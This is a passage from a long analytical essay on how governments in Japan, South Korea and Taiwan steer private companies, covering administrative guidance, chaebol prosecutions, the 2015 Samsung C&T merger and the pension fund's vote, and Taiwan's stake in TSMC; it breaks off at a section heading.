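Under these rules, the ministry official who threatened Sumitomo Metals' coal imports over a steel quota in 1965 would have broken the law. But he made the threat in public, which a more careful official would avoid. Ginsburg gives the example of a company that declines to join a "voluntary" export limit and some months later cannot get a permit it needs for a factory. To use the Act, the company would have to show that the ministry withheld the permit because of the refusal, and the ministry will probably have another reason on file.

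The chapter on guidance sets no penalty for an official who retaliates. The Act also exempts several kinds of guidance, including prosecutors' requests in criminal cases and requests for information that a ministry needs for its work. Because of the second exemption, the ban on retaliation may not cover a ministry's request for a technology company's technical records.

The courts had already given companies some protection by holding that once a company clearly refuses guidance, officials must stop withholding whatever it has applied for. But the courts generally reviewed only formal acts that changed someone's legal rights, and guidance by definition is not such an act. They also rarely ruled against the state, reversing the agency in 1.8 percent of administrative cases in 1975 and 4.4 percent in 1990, according to figures Ginsburg quotes. The low rate could mean that officials mostly obeyed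 the law, but it gave companies little encouragement to sue the ministries that licensed them.

Ginsburg concludes that the Japanese Act does very little to constrain officials, who drafted it themselves. He attributes this to the LDP's long rule, which gave it little reason to open up policymaking, whereas in Korea no party could count on staying dominant, so politicians had more to gain from open procedures. Korea passed its own act in 1996, and Taiwan has since done the same. Ginsburg's verdict is an early one, and the law may have changed habits slowly. Japan's Act also passed while the LDP was in opposition, which is slightly awkward for his theory. Still, I expect a company to get more from the Act's rule on written requests than from its ban on retaliation, because a written request can at least be passed to a newspaper.

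### Prosecutors and the founder of Hyundai

In 1992 Chung Ju-yung, the founder of Hyundai, ran for president of South Korea, which no chaebol owner could have dared to do under Chun. On 10 January, the day he founded his party, the tax office announced a charge of 136.1 billion won against his group. Prosecutors then had his son Chung Mong-hun arrested for tax evasion. The securities regulator rejected the group's requests to issue shares and bonds. The finance minister and Hyundai's main bank demanded the return of more than 240 billion won in advances, and the bank refused all new loans until Hyundai paid in August. Officials questioned managers at another bank about lending to a Hyundai company.

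Chung came third with 16 percent of the vote. A court then sentenced him to three years in prison for offences that included spending 43.3 billion won of Hyundai Heavy Industries' money on his campaign. An appeal court suspended the sentence, and President Kim Young-sam pardoned him in 1994.

Kim Joongi, the source of this account, records two readings: the government was taking revenge on a challenger, or it was stopping a tycoon from buying the presidency with his companies' money. Both have some merit. Chung did take the money, and a democracy has good reason to punish that. But a campaign finance offence does not explain why Hyundai couldn't issue bonds, and the timing of the tax announcement was suspiciously convenient.

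Hyundai fared far better than Kukje. Its founder had a public trial and an appeal, and his family kept the group. But neither the Kukje ruling nor a law on guidance would have helped him much, because both deal with officials who act without legal authority, and the tax office and prosecutors had that authority. Many chaebol owners had broken some law, which left them vulnerable to any government that chose when to enforce it.

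### The Big Deals

The financial crisis of 1997 tested how far an elected government would go in directing companies. That December, Korea accepted a $55 billion rescue led by the International Monetary Fund and elected Kim Dae-jung, a former dissident, as president. Half of the 30 largest chaebol eventually collapsed. The new government wanted the survivors to stop duplicating each other's businesses, so it promoted a series of swaps known as the Big Deals. Samsung was to sell its car business to Daewoo, and LG its semiconductor business to Hyundai.

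The groups had not agreed on the deals by the summer of 1998, and the government "stepped up the pressure", in a phrase Kim quotes. LG gave up its chip company to Hyundai in 1999, but Samsung's sale to Daewoo fell through despite the pressure.

The crisis had given the government more power over credit than it had held for years. The government had just nationalised three large banks, including Korea First, and the five largest groups owed half of all corporate debt. A group that lost its Korean lenders in 1998 would have struggled to replace them abroad, because foreign lenders had gone from renewing 80 percent of maturing Korean loans in October 1997 to only 30 percent in December.

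Selling was the safest choice for LG even if it thought the plan was a mistake. Refusing would have risked its credit and thereby endangered its other businesses. LG could have gone to court, but the Kukje litigation gave it little reason to expect to win. A sale to Hyundai was a contract between private companies, of the kind that the Seoul High Court had refused to undo in 1994. LG would probably have had to prove duress, as in the case of the finance company's shares, while still asking state-owned banks to renew its loans.

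The Big Deals show that an election and a constitutional court did not guarantee a firm's freedom to refuse the government, at least when the firm was in debt and the country was in crisis. In the government's defence, a lender that rescues an overextended borrower usually demands that it sell something, and the public was paying for this rescue. LG also negotiated over a plan that everyone knew about, and the rest of the group survived. But a private creditor would have cared mainly about getting its money back, while the government owned banks, supervised the others and had its own idea of which company should make chips.

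### Appointments

Korean presidents also kept the power to choose the heads of state-owned companies, which buy a great deal from private firms. Min (2011) notes in *Former Officials and Subsidies to State-Owned Enterprises* that many of these heads are replaced whenever the political leadership changes. Koreans call the newcomers "parachutes" because they drop in from outside.

Schoenherr (2017), in *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions*, measured how political connections affect public contracts in South Korea. Lee Myung-bak, a businessman who had graduated from Korea University's business school and run Hyundai Engineering & Construction, won the presidency in December 2007. Schoenherr counted a private company as connected if its chief executive came from that school or company when Lee won his party's nomination that August. This covered 59 of 630 listed companies. He kept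 the list fixed so that a company could not become "connected" by hiring one of Lee's friends later.

After Lee's appointments, people from these two networks ran 12 of 42 state companies, up from 3. Over the same period, the number of chief prosecutors from Korea University rose from 5 to 11.

Connected companies might have won more work simply because they were growing or because Lee favoured their industries. To deal with this, Schoenherr compared how the same private company fared with different state companies. Suppose Lee puts a Korea University graduate in charge of state company A but not of B. A connected builder's yearly contracts rise by 5 billion won at A and 1 billion at B. An unconnected builder's rise by 2 billion at A and 1 billion at B. The effect of the connection is then:

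(5 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 3 billion won

The first bracket removes anything that helped the connected builder everywhere, and the second removes any general increase in spending at A.

Connected companies' yearly public contracts rose by about 3 percent of their assets relative to other companies, or 30 billion won for a company with assets of one trillion won. Construction contracts that went to connected companies were about 10 percentage points more likely to go wrong, for example through delays or building mistakes, and about 5 points more likely to rise in price. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr 2019), the *Journal of Finance* version, reports the same main results. The problems came entirely from contracts between a state company and a private one whose heads shared a network, where the chance of a bad outcome was about 40 points higher. Schoenherr roughly estimates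 that favouring Lee's networks cost 0.41 percent of GDP a year.

The contracts that heads of state companies gave to old classmates did not go well, which is hard to explain if the heads simply knew their classmates better and picked the reliable ones. Schoenherr also looked at contracts that state companies had awarded just before a connected head took over. These went no worse than others, although their prices still rose more often. So the new heads were mostly choosing the wrong companies, and were also more generous when those companies asked for more money.

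Lee may never have asked for any of this. Companies gained in the same way from alumni networks unconnected to him, and they gained nothing extra when he replaced one Korea University graduate with another. By choosing people from his own circles, he increased the public money that passed through those circles. That is difficult for a court to stop, because there is no order to annul. The study covers only one presidency, and Schoenherr could not say whether Lee was worse than others, because the networks of his predecessor and his successor, Park Geun-hye, were harder to trace. Park's dealings with Samsung later helped to end her presidency.

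Even private banks hired executives from Lee's networks after the election to get closer to his government. Moon and Schoenherr estimate in *The Rise of a Network* that favouring companies in the same network cost the banks 0.045 percent of GDP. The banks were trying to please Lee, and the study gives no evidence that he had asked them to, whereas Chun had to order a bank to do what he wanted.

In Japan people move in the opposite direction. Under amakudari, literally "descent from heaven", retiring officials take jobs in the companies and associations that their ministries oversee. The practice could strengthen either side. The ministry gains a contact inside the company, and the company gains someone who knows which official to call. An official who hopes for such a job may also go easy on a future employer. Ginsburg observes that former bureaucrats played such a large part in business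 and politics that the boundaries between bureaucrats, businesspeople and politicians are hard to determine. This shows how close the groups were, but not who benefited. The Korean results give some reason to suspect that personal ties distort decisions, although they concern classmates and former colleagues, not retired regulators.

### Did the developmental state end?

Ginsburg is among those who think state direction of industry was at least giving way. The summary of his work in *Administrative Law and Governance in Asia* describes a more market-oriented "regulatory state" emerging in many Asian countries, with more emphasis on transparency. In this view, officials increasingly write and enforce rules, and leave companies to decide what to make.

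*When old institutions pay off* (Yang and Yun, 2023) finds more continuity. Yang and Yun studied what the Korean government did after July 2019, when Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. President Moon Jae-in promised to build up small domestic suppliers, and his government raised the budget for this from 1.1 trillion won in 2019 to 2.6 trillion in 2021. But it wanted visible results quickly, so it relied again on the old alliance with the chaebol. Two of the new domestic sources were subsidiaries of SK, and few independent small firms got into the supply chains of Samsung and SK Hynix.

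This is good evidence that the alliance survived, but it also shows that the state had lost much of its ability to discipline its partners. A minister complained that Samsung and SK were not buying materials from small Korean firms. Park Chung-hee would have had ways to make them do so. Moon's government offered subsidies and a platform for cooperation, which the chaebol used for financial help and business advice but not for sharing technology widely. "Adapted" is probably the better word for Korea, as long as the state's weaker position is made clear.

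Cheang (2024), in *Why mission-directed governance risks authoritarianism*, argues that this loss was to be expected. He is criticising the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who wants governments to organise society around ambitious missions such as a green economy. Cheang accepts that democracies can run industrial policies, but he objects to making a mission the state's central way of governing. Such a state promises direction in an uncertain world, he says, and it will tend toward a single goal because it cannot keep that promise while pursuing many competing ones. But citizens disagree about goals, and companies that experiment with new methods often discover new aims. A government that insists on its original direction must eventually overrule or discipline them.

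Cheang's main evidence is East Asia. Korea and Taiwan repressed workers while they pursued growth, and the state became less able to steer the economy once voters and interest groups had more ways to block it. Japan was democratic throughout, so it looks like an exception, but Cheang replies that its bureaucrats drafted nearly all important laws and had very little accountability to the public.

Mazzucato answers that citizens should help choose the missions, that there can be several, and that companies should be free to decide how to achieve them. Cheang responds that this is just ordinary democracy, so the theory is unnecessary. But ordinary democracy is a good way to choose a mission. A legislature can fund a chip programme for five years, set its limits in a statute and cancel it after the next election. Cheang's argument assumes a government that pursues its mission with complete consistency,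 and he admits that nobody has yet built such a state in the West.

The history also fits Cheang's conclusion less well than he suggests. Park seized power before he built Korea's developmental state, so the mission can't have caused the dictatorship, even if it helped justify it. When democracy came, the mission gave way. Cheang is more persuasive about emergencies, which he thinks make people readier to accept a single goal and harsh means of reaching it. The Big Deals fit that description. Kim Dae-jung had spent much of his life opposing dictators, but during the worst economic crisis in decades his government pressed a company to give up its chip business.

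## Samsung, the presidency and the pension fund, 2015 to 2026

Park Geun-hye, the daughter of Park Chung-hee, was an elected president. In 2015 she used the public pension fund to help the family that controlled Samsung keep control of the group, whereas President Chun had used a bank in 1985 to take a business group from its owner. The National Pension Service (NPS) invests Koreans' compulsory pension contributions, and its shares in one Samsung company gave it the deciding vote on a merger that the family badly wanted.

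### What Lee Jae-yong needed

Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, had a heart attack on 10 May 2014 and never returned to work. His son Lee Jae-yong was the expected successor, but he would owe a huge inheritance tax on his father's shares, and he owned less than 1 percent of Samsung Electronics, the group's most valuable company. He owned about 23 percent of Cheil Industries, a fashion and amusement-park business near the top of the group's chain of shareholdings. Another affiliate, the construction and trading company Samsung C&T, held a 4.1 percent stake in Samsung Electronics, according to Fortune (2015). Lee Jae-yong owned no shares in C&T, but if Cheil absorbed it, he would become a major shareholder in the company that held that stake without having to buy more shares.

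The two companies announced the merger on 26 May 2015. Cheil would pay in its own shares, at 0.35 of a Cheil share for each C&T share. Lee benefited from a low ratio because every new Cheil share diluted his own holding. He held about 16.5 percent of the merged company. The pension fund's analysts first thought the right ratio was 0.64, which would have left him with about 13 percent. A C&T investor with 1,000 shares would then have received 640 Cheil shares instead of 350.

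Korean law ties the merger ratio for listed companies to recent share prices, so Samsung could not set the 0.35 ratio directly, but it did control the timing of the merger. A governance adviser told the pension fund that the companies had chosen the worst moment for C&T's shareholders, when C&T's shares were at a five-year low relative to book value. C&T's holdings in other Samsung companies were worth more than $10 billion, according to Business Recorder, while Cheil's offer valued all of C&T at $8 billion.

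This doesn't prove the price was unfair. C&T's shares had traded below the value of its assets for years. On 1 July a Seoul court refused to block the shareholders' vote because it did not find the ratio "manifestly unfair". Elliott, an American hedge fund that owned 7.12 percent of C&T, campaigned against the merger anyway.

### Why the fund's vote decided it

The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast at C&T's meeting on 17 July, and it got 69.53 percent. IndustryWeek's *Samsung Wins Merger Approval after Bitter Fight* reports that holders of 83.6 percent of the voting shares took part. Samsung therefore needed 55.7 percent of all voting shares and got 58.1 percent, a margin of about 2.4 percent of the voting shares.

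The pension fund held several times that. KED Global's *S.Korea files to revoke PCA ruling in favor of Elliott* (2023) puts its stake at 11.21 percent, and a later English court judgment puts it at 11.94. Even with the lower figure, and assuming that everyone else voted as they did, the merger would have failed without the fund's support:

| What the fund does | Votes in favour (% of all votes) | Votes cast (% of all votes) | Share in favour |
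| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for | 58.1 | 83.6 | 69.5% |
| Stays away | 46.9 | 72.4 | 64.8% |
| Votes against | 46.9 | 83.6 | 56.1% |

Samsung would have lost the merger vote even if the fund had stayed away, so a president who wanted the merger had to get the fund to vote for it.

### Eleven days in the summer of 2015

The fullest account of how the government secured that vote comes from an English judge, Lord Justice Foxton (2026), in *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP*. He drew on Korean court records and evidence from an international arbitration.

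Under its guidelines, the fund was supposed to oppose any merger likely to damage shareholder value and to send difficult decisions to a committee of outside experts. The committee had recently rejected a similar merger at the SK group. On 29 June Park told her senior secretaries "to take good care of the NPS voting rights", which they understood as an order to get the merger through. The order reached the health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, whose ministry oversees the fund.

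The next day ministry officials told the fund to let its internal investment committee decide. They made clear which decision they wanted, and added "do not say the Minister of Health and Welfare was involved". Fund staff argued unsuccessfully for following the usual procedure. Ministry officials had estimated how each of the nine experts would vote. They expected eight to split evenly and the ninth to abstain, so they kept the question from going to the experts.

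The fund also needed figures to justify voting yes. Its research team lowered its estimate of the fair ratio from 0.64 to 0.46, which still left the fund with a loss. The team was then told to find about 2 trillion won in benefits from combining the businesses, roughly enough to cancel the loss. It raised its forecast of sales growth in steps of 5 percent until the benefits reached that amount, which took four hours. An analyst later said the team had reached the figure "by arbitrarily multiplying numbers together".

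The investment committee met on 10 July. Its chair, the fund's chief investment officer Hong Wan-seon, had asked four members to view the merger favourably. Eight of the 12 members voted for it. If two of the eight had voted the other way, the decision would have gone to the experts. The experts' chairman called bypassing them "extremely inappropriate" and tried to convene a meeting. The minister personally telephoned one expert to prevent it.

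Only eight people received Chun's order to break up Kukje. Many more people knew about Park's order, and several objected, but the vote went ahead. Officials had written memos, vote counts and a paper setting out scenarios for handling the experts, so prosecutors could later trace the order from the president's office down to a spreadsheet.

### Payments to a friend

Park had a confidante, Choi Soon-sil, who held no public office. Samsung paid Choi's German company for her daughter's equestrian training, supplied three expensive horses, and gave money to a winter sports centre run by Choi's niece. The Supreme Court eventually treated about 8.6 billion won of this (roughly $7 million) as bribes. Samsung and other chaebol also donated to two foundations that Choi effectively controlled, much as chaebol had given to foundations favoured by Chun's government. The courts did not count Samsung's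 donations to Choi's foundations as bribes.

It is less clear that the money bought the pension fund's vote. Lee met Park privately in September 2014, and Foxton thinks it likely that they discussed the merger and that she supported it, but he did not decide whether she got anything in return. Lee and Park met again on 25 July 2015, eight days after the shareholders had voted. The judges in Park's trial found that Lee had sought her help with his succession, but because of the timing they did not find that he had sought it for the merger.

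Park gave investigators another explanation, saying she had found it "regrettable and worrisome" that a foreign hedge fund was attacking a leading Korean company. This was self-serving, but a patriotic motive is quite believable, and her staff's notes mention Elliott constantly. Such a motive makes the case more worrying, because a law against bribery can deter a president who sells favours but not one who sincerely believes that the national interest requires the pension fund to vote for Samsung.

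### Park's removal and the trials

The public learned of Choi's role in October 2016, when the broadcaster JTBC reported that she had been editing presidential speeches. Huge weekly protests followed. The National Assembly impeached Park on 9 December, with votes from many members of her own party, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed her on 10 March 2017, partly because she had asked companies to donate to Choi's foundations. The court reasoned that a company could hardly refuse such a request from a president, so Park had infringed the companies' property rights and their freedom to manage themselves. In the Kukje case, by contrast, the court had treated ordinary official guidance as a recommendation.

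The criminal cases took longer:

- **Park.** A court sentenced her to 24 years in April 2018 for bribery, abuse of power and coercion. An appeal court raised this to 25 years, and a retrial in July 2020 reduced it to 20.
- **Moon and Hong.** A court gave each of them two and a half years in June 2017 for their part in the fund's vote. Joyce Lee, reporting for Reuters, notes that the Supreme Court confirmed the former minister's sentence in 2022.
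- **Lee Jae-yong.** A court gave him five years in August 2017. In February 2018 an appeal court halved this and suspended it, so he walked free. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in August 2019, and in January 2021 he went back to prison for two and a half years.

When the court first convicted Lee, the columnist Andrew Salmon (2017) advised readers not to bet on his serving his time. Lee served about 18 months in total. The justice ministry paroled him in August 2021, and President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned him a year later, saying the economy needed him. Yoon had been a senior member of the prosecution team that first put Lee in prison. The pardon lifted a five-year restriction on Lee's employment, and within months he was Samsung Electronics' executive chairman. Park Geun-hye's successor, Moon Jae-in, had already pardoned her in December 2021, after she had spent almost five years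 in custody.

Prosecutors also charged Lee over the merger, alleging market manipulation and accounting fraud. A Seoul court acquitted him in February 2024, the High Court upheld the acquittal a year later, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecutors' last appeal on 17 July 2025, ten years after the shareholders' vote. The acquittal does not contradict the bribery conviction. The High Court accepted that the merger had served both Lee's succession and C&T's business, and it repeatedly said that prosecutors had not proved their allegations to the criminal standard, but it did not say that the government had been entitled to direct the fund's vote.

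### Who got compensation

Korean shareholders mostly lost in court. One group failed to get a Seoul court to annul the merger in October 2017. Others sought damages and lost in 2022 because the judges found it hard to say that Hong had changed the committee's votes. Some who had refused the merger and demanded that C&T buy their shares won a higher price from the Supreme Court in 2022. The rest were left in much the same position as Yang Jung-mo after the Kukje ruling, since official wrongdoing had been established but the transaction stood.

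American investors can also take claims against the Korean government to international arbitrators under the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. Elliott did so in 2018 and asked for $770 million. In June 2023 the arbitrators found that Korea had breached the treaty, and after a correction they set damages at $48.49 million. The Korea Times reported a total of $107.8 million with interest and legal fees.

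Korea challenged the award in London, the legal seat of the arbitration. One of its main arguments was that the pension fund is not part of the state, and in February 2026 Foxton agreed. He reasoned that the fund is a separate legal person, set up to operate with significant independence, and that it largely does so, although the president appoints and can remove its chief executive. The question was close, and the six arbitrators in the Elliott case and a parallel one had split four to two in favour of treating the fund as an organ of the state in practice. The justice minister welcomed "a valuable ruling that protected the National Pension Service" at a briefing reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't wins court challenge of ISDS ruling ordering Korea to pay $100M* (2026).

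The government's victory lasted seven months. The court sent the case back to the arbitrators, who had to decide whether the government had caused Elliott's loss even if the pension fund was independent. On 30 September 2026 they found that it had. Elliott Investment Management's *Arbitral tribunal orders South Korea to pay 113 million dollars* (2026), the hedge fund's own statement, says the arbitrators concluded that the pension fund would have voted against the merger if the government had not interfered. The justice ministry said on 28 October that it would not contest the ruling, according to The Korea Times' *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case* (2026), which gives the amount owed as about 153 billion won.

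Mason, another American investor in C&T, won a similar award in April 2024. A Singapore court rejected Korea's challenge in 2025, and the government decided not to appeal.

Foxton's ruling on the fund and the arbitrators' final ruling are uncomfortably compatible. The pension fund was legally separate from the government, but in July 2015 it still did what the government told it to do. The damages are being paid with public money, and Lee still controls Samsung.

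### Do Korean courts go easy on chaebol?

The courts gave Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, suspended sentences in the 1990s and again in 2009, and President Lee Myung-bak pardoned him within months of the second. Hyundai Motor's chairman received a three-year sentence for embezzlement and illegal self-dealing, but an appeal court suspended it, demanded a donation of $1 billion to charity, and cited his contribution to the economy. He too received a pardon, in 2008. Koreans call the usual outcome the "three-five rule", meaning a three-year prison sentence suspended for five years.

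Two studies suggest that the pattern extended beyond a few famous defendants. *Too Big to Jail?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2016) examined managers of listed companies convicted of embezzlement or breach of duty between 2004 and 2008. According to ProMarket, none of the 28 defendants from large business groups went to prison, compared with 19 of the 50 others. If each of the 28 had independently faced the same 38 percent chance of prison, the probability that all of them would avoid it would be less than one in 500,000 (0.62^28). Luck therefore does not explain the gap, though differences between the crimes might explain part of it. Convicted managers outside the large groups also usually lost their jobs, while those inside them did not.

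Choi, Kang and Lee (2018), in *What Constitutes “Too Big to Jail?”*, used a larger sample of 252 offenders sentenced between 2000 and 2007. Chaebol defendants were 9.9 percent less likely to go to prison, and their prison terms were 19 months shorter. The gap in suspended sentences was 11.2 percent for the ten largest groups and 8.7 percent for smaller ones. These results held when the researchers controlled for the quality of the defence lawyers. One reason, based on the sentencing opinions, is that judges often accepted that a defendant who had moved money between affiliates was helping the group and not himself, an argument that chaebol defendants could make more easily.

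Judges' careers may matter too, since many leave the bench in their forties or fifties for firms that represent chaebol. *Quantifying the Impact of the Revolving Door* finds that white-collar offenders were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a suspended sentence if a recently retired senior judge defended them. The advantage disappeared once the lawyer had been off the bench for a year, which suggests that it came from connections more than skill. It also disappeared when the press covered the case.

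Some evidence points the other way. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) summarises research finding that courts were tougher on controlling shareholders than on hired professional chief executives, none of whom went to prison. All the sentencing data are also old, and by the 2010s courts were sending some chaebol heads to prison. SK's Chey Tae-won served more than two years before Park Geun-hye pardoned him in August 2015.

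Lee Jae-yong's case seems to combine the old leniency with a newer severity. Embezzlement on the scale the Supreme Court found carried a minimum sentence of five years. The last court, ruling under national attention, halved that but did not suspend the sentence, though many had predicted it would. If press coverage removes the leniency, courts would treat a quiet arrangement between a ministry and a company's research division much less severely than a scandal involving a president.

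### KT and POSCO

The pension fund also has influence over companies that no family controls. The telephone company KT and the steelmaker POSCO were once state enterprises. After privatisation, their shares were spread among many small holders, and the fund became the largest shareholder in each.

Asia Economy's *KT and POSCO Self-Renewal?* lists five consecutive POSCO chairmen who left after a new president took office, from the Kim Dae-jung administration to Moon Jae-in's. Some would have left anyway because they were serving fixed terms, but five in a row is hard to explain as coincidence.

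The best-documented case is KT's. In December 2022, seven months after Yoon became president, the heads of the pension fund publicly criticised companies without a controlling owner for letting their chief executives reappoint themselves. KT's board then chose its chief executive, Ku Hyeon-mo, as the only candidate for another term. The fund, which held about 10 percent of KT, objected at once that the process had not been fair or transparent. Ku withdrew in February. According to The Korea Herald's *Political meddling prolongs KT leadership vacuum*, KT's share price had almost doubled in three years, and many people assumed that Ku was leaving because he had taken office under Moon.

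The board nominated another executive. Lawmakers from Yoon's party called him Ku's "avatar", prosecutors opened an investigation into his role in an earlier deal, and he withdrew too. The fund then opposed two outside directors, and three resigned. KT spent months without a permanent chief executive, although its shareholders had never voted Ku down.

With 10 percent of the shares, the fund cannot outvote the other shareholders, so its influence must come partly from elsewhere. In a company with scattered owners, it is the largest shareholder and can defeat a candidate in a close vote. Other investors also treat its statements as a sign of what the government thinks, and KT depends on the government for spectrum and public contracts. A candidate who expects trouble with regulators and prosecutors may well withdraw before the shareholder meeting.

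The fund's complaint was reasonable, since pension savers have an interest in stopping a board from renewing its own chief without competition. The fund's votes can also restrain a chaebol family. In 2019 it voted against keeping Korean Air's chairman, Cho Yang-ho, on the board, and he received 64.1 percent of the vote, short of the two-thirds he needed, according to Seoul Shinmun's *국민연금 주주* (2026). Barring the fund from voting would protect KT's managers from the president, but it would also remove a check on families like the Chos.

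Recent evidence is mixed. POSCO's Choi Jeong-woo took over under Moon Jae-in and completed his term under Yoon, even though the fund's chairman questioned how the company was choosing its next chief. His successor, Chang In-hwa, was still in office in September 2026, more than a year after Lee Jae Myung became president, although the weekly Ilyo Shinmun described his reappointment as uncertain. KT last changed its chief in March 2026, after a serious security breach. NewsTomato's *KT 2대 주주에 국민연금 제치고 웰링턴…주주환원 지각변동 예고* (2026) reports that the fund has also slipped to third place among KT's shareholders, behind Hyundai Motor Group and the American investor Wellington, which probably makes KT harder to pressure. KT now wants to be an AI platform business, so who can unseat its chief executive matters more than it did when the company mainly sold telephone lines.

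### Accountability, or a late and partial correction?

On a hopeful reading, South Korea's checks on the presidency worked. Reporters exposed President Park, citizens protested, legislators from her own party helped to impeach her, and courts imprisoned her, the minister Moon Hyung-pyo, the fund's investment chief and the country's most powerful businessman. In 1994, by contrast, prosecutors declined to charge Chun over Kukje. An official who receives an order like Park's today knows that Moon went to prison, and has a good reason to refuse the order or at least ask for it in writing.

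The case also supports a less hopeful reading. No regulator or court stopped the merger vote in 2015, although Elliott was publicly campaigning against it and the fund's outside experts were protesting. The scandal broke 15 months later because of Choi, whose strange hold on Park fascinated the country. A president without such a friend might have served out her term. Park later left prison early through a pardon and Lee on parole, and the merger survived.

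The trials have probably made explicit orders to the fund much rarer, but they did little about appointments. The health minister still chairs the committee that oversees the fund, and about a third of its members are government officials, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea's pension fund risks overreach in corporate governance* (2026). Seoul Shinmun counts 269 companies in which the fund holds at least 5 percent. Since December 2016 Korea has also had a code that encourages big investors to use their votes more actively. More active voting is good for small shareholders, but it also gives a fund under political influence more occasions to intervene.

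The argument was still going on in December 2026. The fund's chairman, Kim Sung-joo, is a former lawmaker from President Lee's Democratic Party. The opposition People Power Party alleges that the fund delayed selling shares because the government wanted to support share prices before the June local elections, and that the fund lost heavily when the market fell. It has not proved this. The Korea Times' *NPS chief's reappointment raises concerns over fund independence* (2026) reports that ten People Power Party lawmakers have backed bills restricting the appointment of party members and former candidates to the fund's top posts. This was Yoon's party, whose lawmakers attacked KT's nominee in 2023, and it seems to value the fund's independence more now that it is in opposition. As reported, the bills would narrow the president's choice of candidates, but he could still appoint and dismiss the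 fund's chief.

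## Taiwan's share in TSMC, 1986 to 2026

Korea's pension fund helped to unseat the head of KT with about 10 percent of the shares. Taiwan's government owns 6.38 percent of a much more important company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), but shows little sign of picking its managers. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, design. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent, so almost anyone trying to build AGI depends on it. Taiwan's government has more power over TSMC through permits than through shares, and the United States government may have even more power over the company, though it owns no shares.

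### How the state founded the company

In 1985 the government hired Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI, the public research institute. The government then asked him to set up a chip company, TSMC. It provided 48 percent of the capital on condition that Chang recruit a foreign chipmaker to supply the technology. Texas Instruments and Intel turned him down. The Dutch company Philips paid $58 million for 27.5 percent and contributed production technology and licences. The historian Chris Miller recounts these events in *Chip War*.

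The rest of the money came from wealthy Taiwanese families in businesses such as plastics and textiles, few of whom were keen to invest. Ministers telephoned them to ask for money. One businessman refused after three meetings with Chang, but paid after the premier called to remind him how good the government had been to him for twenty years. Taiwan was still under martial law, and the premier did not need to state a penalty. Like the Japanese ministry's guidance to steelmakers, the request had no legal force but was hard to refuse.

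The amount the state itself paid is less clear. Taiwan News reports that its fund invested NT$497 million in 1986, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's figures. If Philips paid $58 million for 27.5 percent, 48 percent at the same price would have cost about $101 million, or roughly NT$3.6 billion at the time. The National Development Fund's *2024 Annual Report* lists NT$497 million as the "investment balance" for a holding dating from December 1986, so the figure is probably what the fund paid for the shares it kept after selling most of its original stake.

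By 2004 the stake was down to 7.4 percent, and the government wanted to sell more to raise money. Taipei Times reported that it faced a record budget deficit of NT$304 billion and might sell as many as 770 million shares. At that day's price of NT$49.70, the shares would have raised about NT$38 billion. An official said the state fund that held them would talk to TSMC before deciding. Most of the sale cannot have gone ahead, because 770 million shares were around 3 percent of the company and the state's stake has fallen by only about one percentage point since then.

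### What 6.38 percent gives the government

The National Development Fund was TSMC's largest single shareholder in December 2024. It is second on the company's list of its largest shareholders, after a 20.49 percent entry that combines the many investors who hold TSMC through certificates traded in New York. The government of Singapore held 2.63 percent and Norway's central bank 1.78 percent.

Ministers run the fund. The head of the National Development Council, a cabinet planning body, chairs the fund's management committee, and the economy minister is its deputy chair. TSMC lists the council's current head, Yeh Chun-hsien, as the fund's representative on its ten-member board.

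Seven of the other nine directors are independent of TSMC's management, though not necessarily of any government. Five are American and one is British. The seventh, Lin Chuan, may be sympathetic to Yeh because he is a former premier of Taiwan and a senior adviser to its president.

The fund can change its representative on TSMC's board without asking the other shareholders. According to TSMC, it did so in June 2024, two days after shareholders elected the board. It replaced Kung Ming-hsin, who later became economy minister. His ministry now decides whether TSMC may build factories abroad. In July 2026 he assured the public that American capacity was unlikely to match Taiwan's, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

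One seat does not block much. Under Taiwan's Company Act, the main decisions work like this:

| Decision | Who takes it | Can the state's stake block it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a factory, at home or abroad | The board, by majority | No, it has one vote in ten |
| Choosing or dismissing the chief executive | The board, by majority | No |
| Electing directors | Shareholders | No, and it cannot be sure of its own seat |
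| Merging, changing the articles, removing a director | Shareholders, by a majority of votes cast if holders of two-thirds of all shares attend | Only if the vote is close |

Suppose that 85 percent of TSMC's shares vote on a merger. Attendance is above two-thirds, so the merger needs only a simple majority of the votes, or just over 42.5 percent of all shares. (With lower attendance, it would need two-thirds of the votes cast.) The government's fund has 6.4 percent and the other voters have 78.6 percent. To pass, the merger needs the support of about 46 percent of the other votes if the fund votes yes (36.1/78.6), and about 54 percent if it votes no (42.5/78.6). The government decides the outcome only when the other shareholders' support falls between those figures. Korea's pension fund was in that position in 2015, but TSMC has no controlling family pushing through a merger that many investors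 dislike.

The fund cannot guarantee Yeh's seat with its own votes. In an election for ten directors, each share carries ten votes, and its owner may give all ten to one candidate. An investor with more than one-eleventh of the votes (9.1 percent) is sure of a seat, because ten rivals cannot all get more. At 85 percent turnout, the fund has 7.5 percent of the votes. TSMC also counts the independent seats separately, which raises the share needed to guarantee a seat. In practice, the board includes the state's representative on its own list of candidates, and in 2024 no shareholder nominated anyone else. The government also has no golden share, which Taiwanese law allows only in companies whose stock is not publicly issued.

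The seat's main benefit is information. TSMC's managers report to the board every quarter on strategy and risk, so a minister hears about plans for new factories before investors do. In February 2025 Yeh's predecessor flew to the United States for a board meeting on the Arizona plants, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips.

TSMC's history suggests that the government stays out of appointments. Morris Chang chaired the company from 1987 until he retired in 2018, while Taiwan's presidency changed parties three times. Over a similar period, five POSCO chairmen in a row left after a new Korean president took office. The government's inability to outvote TSMC's other shareholders is weaker evidence, since the Korean fund could not outvote KT's other shareholders either.

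### Permission to build abroad

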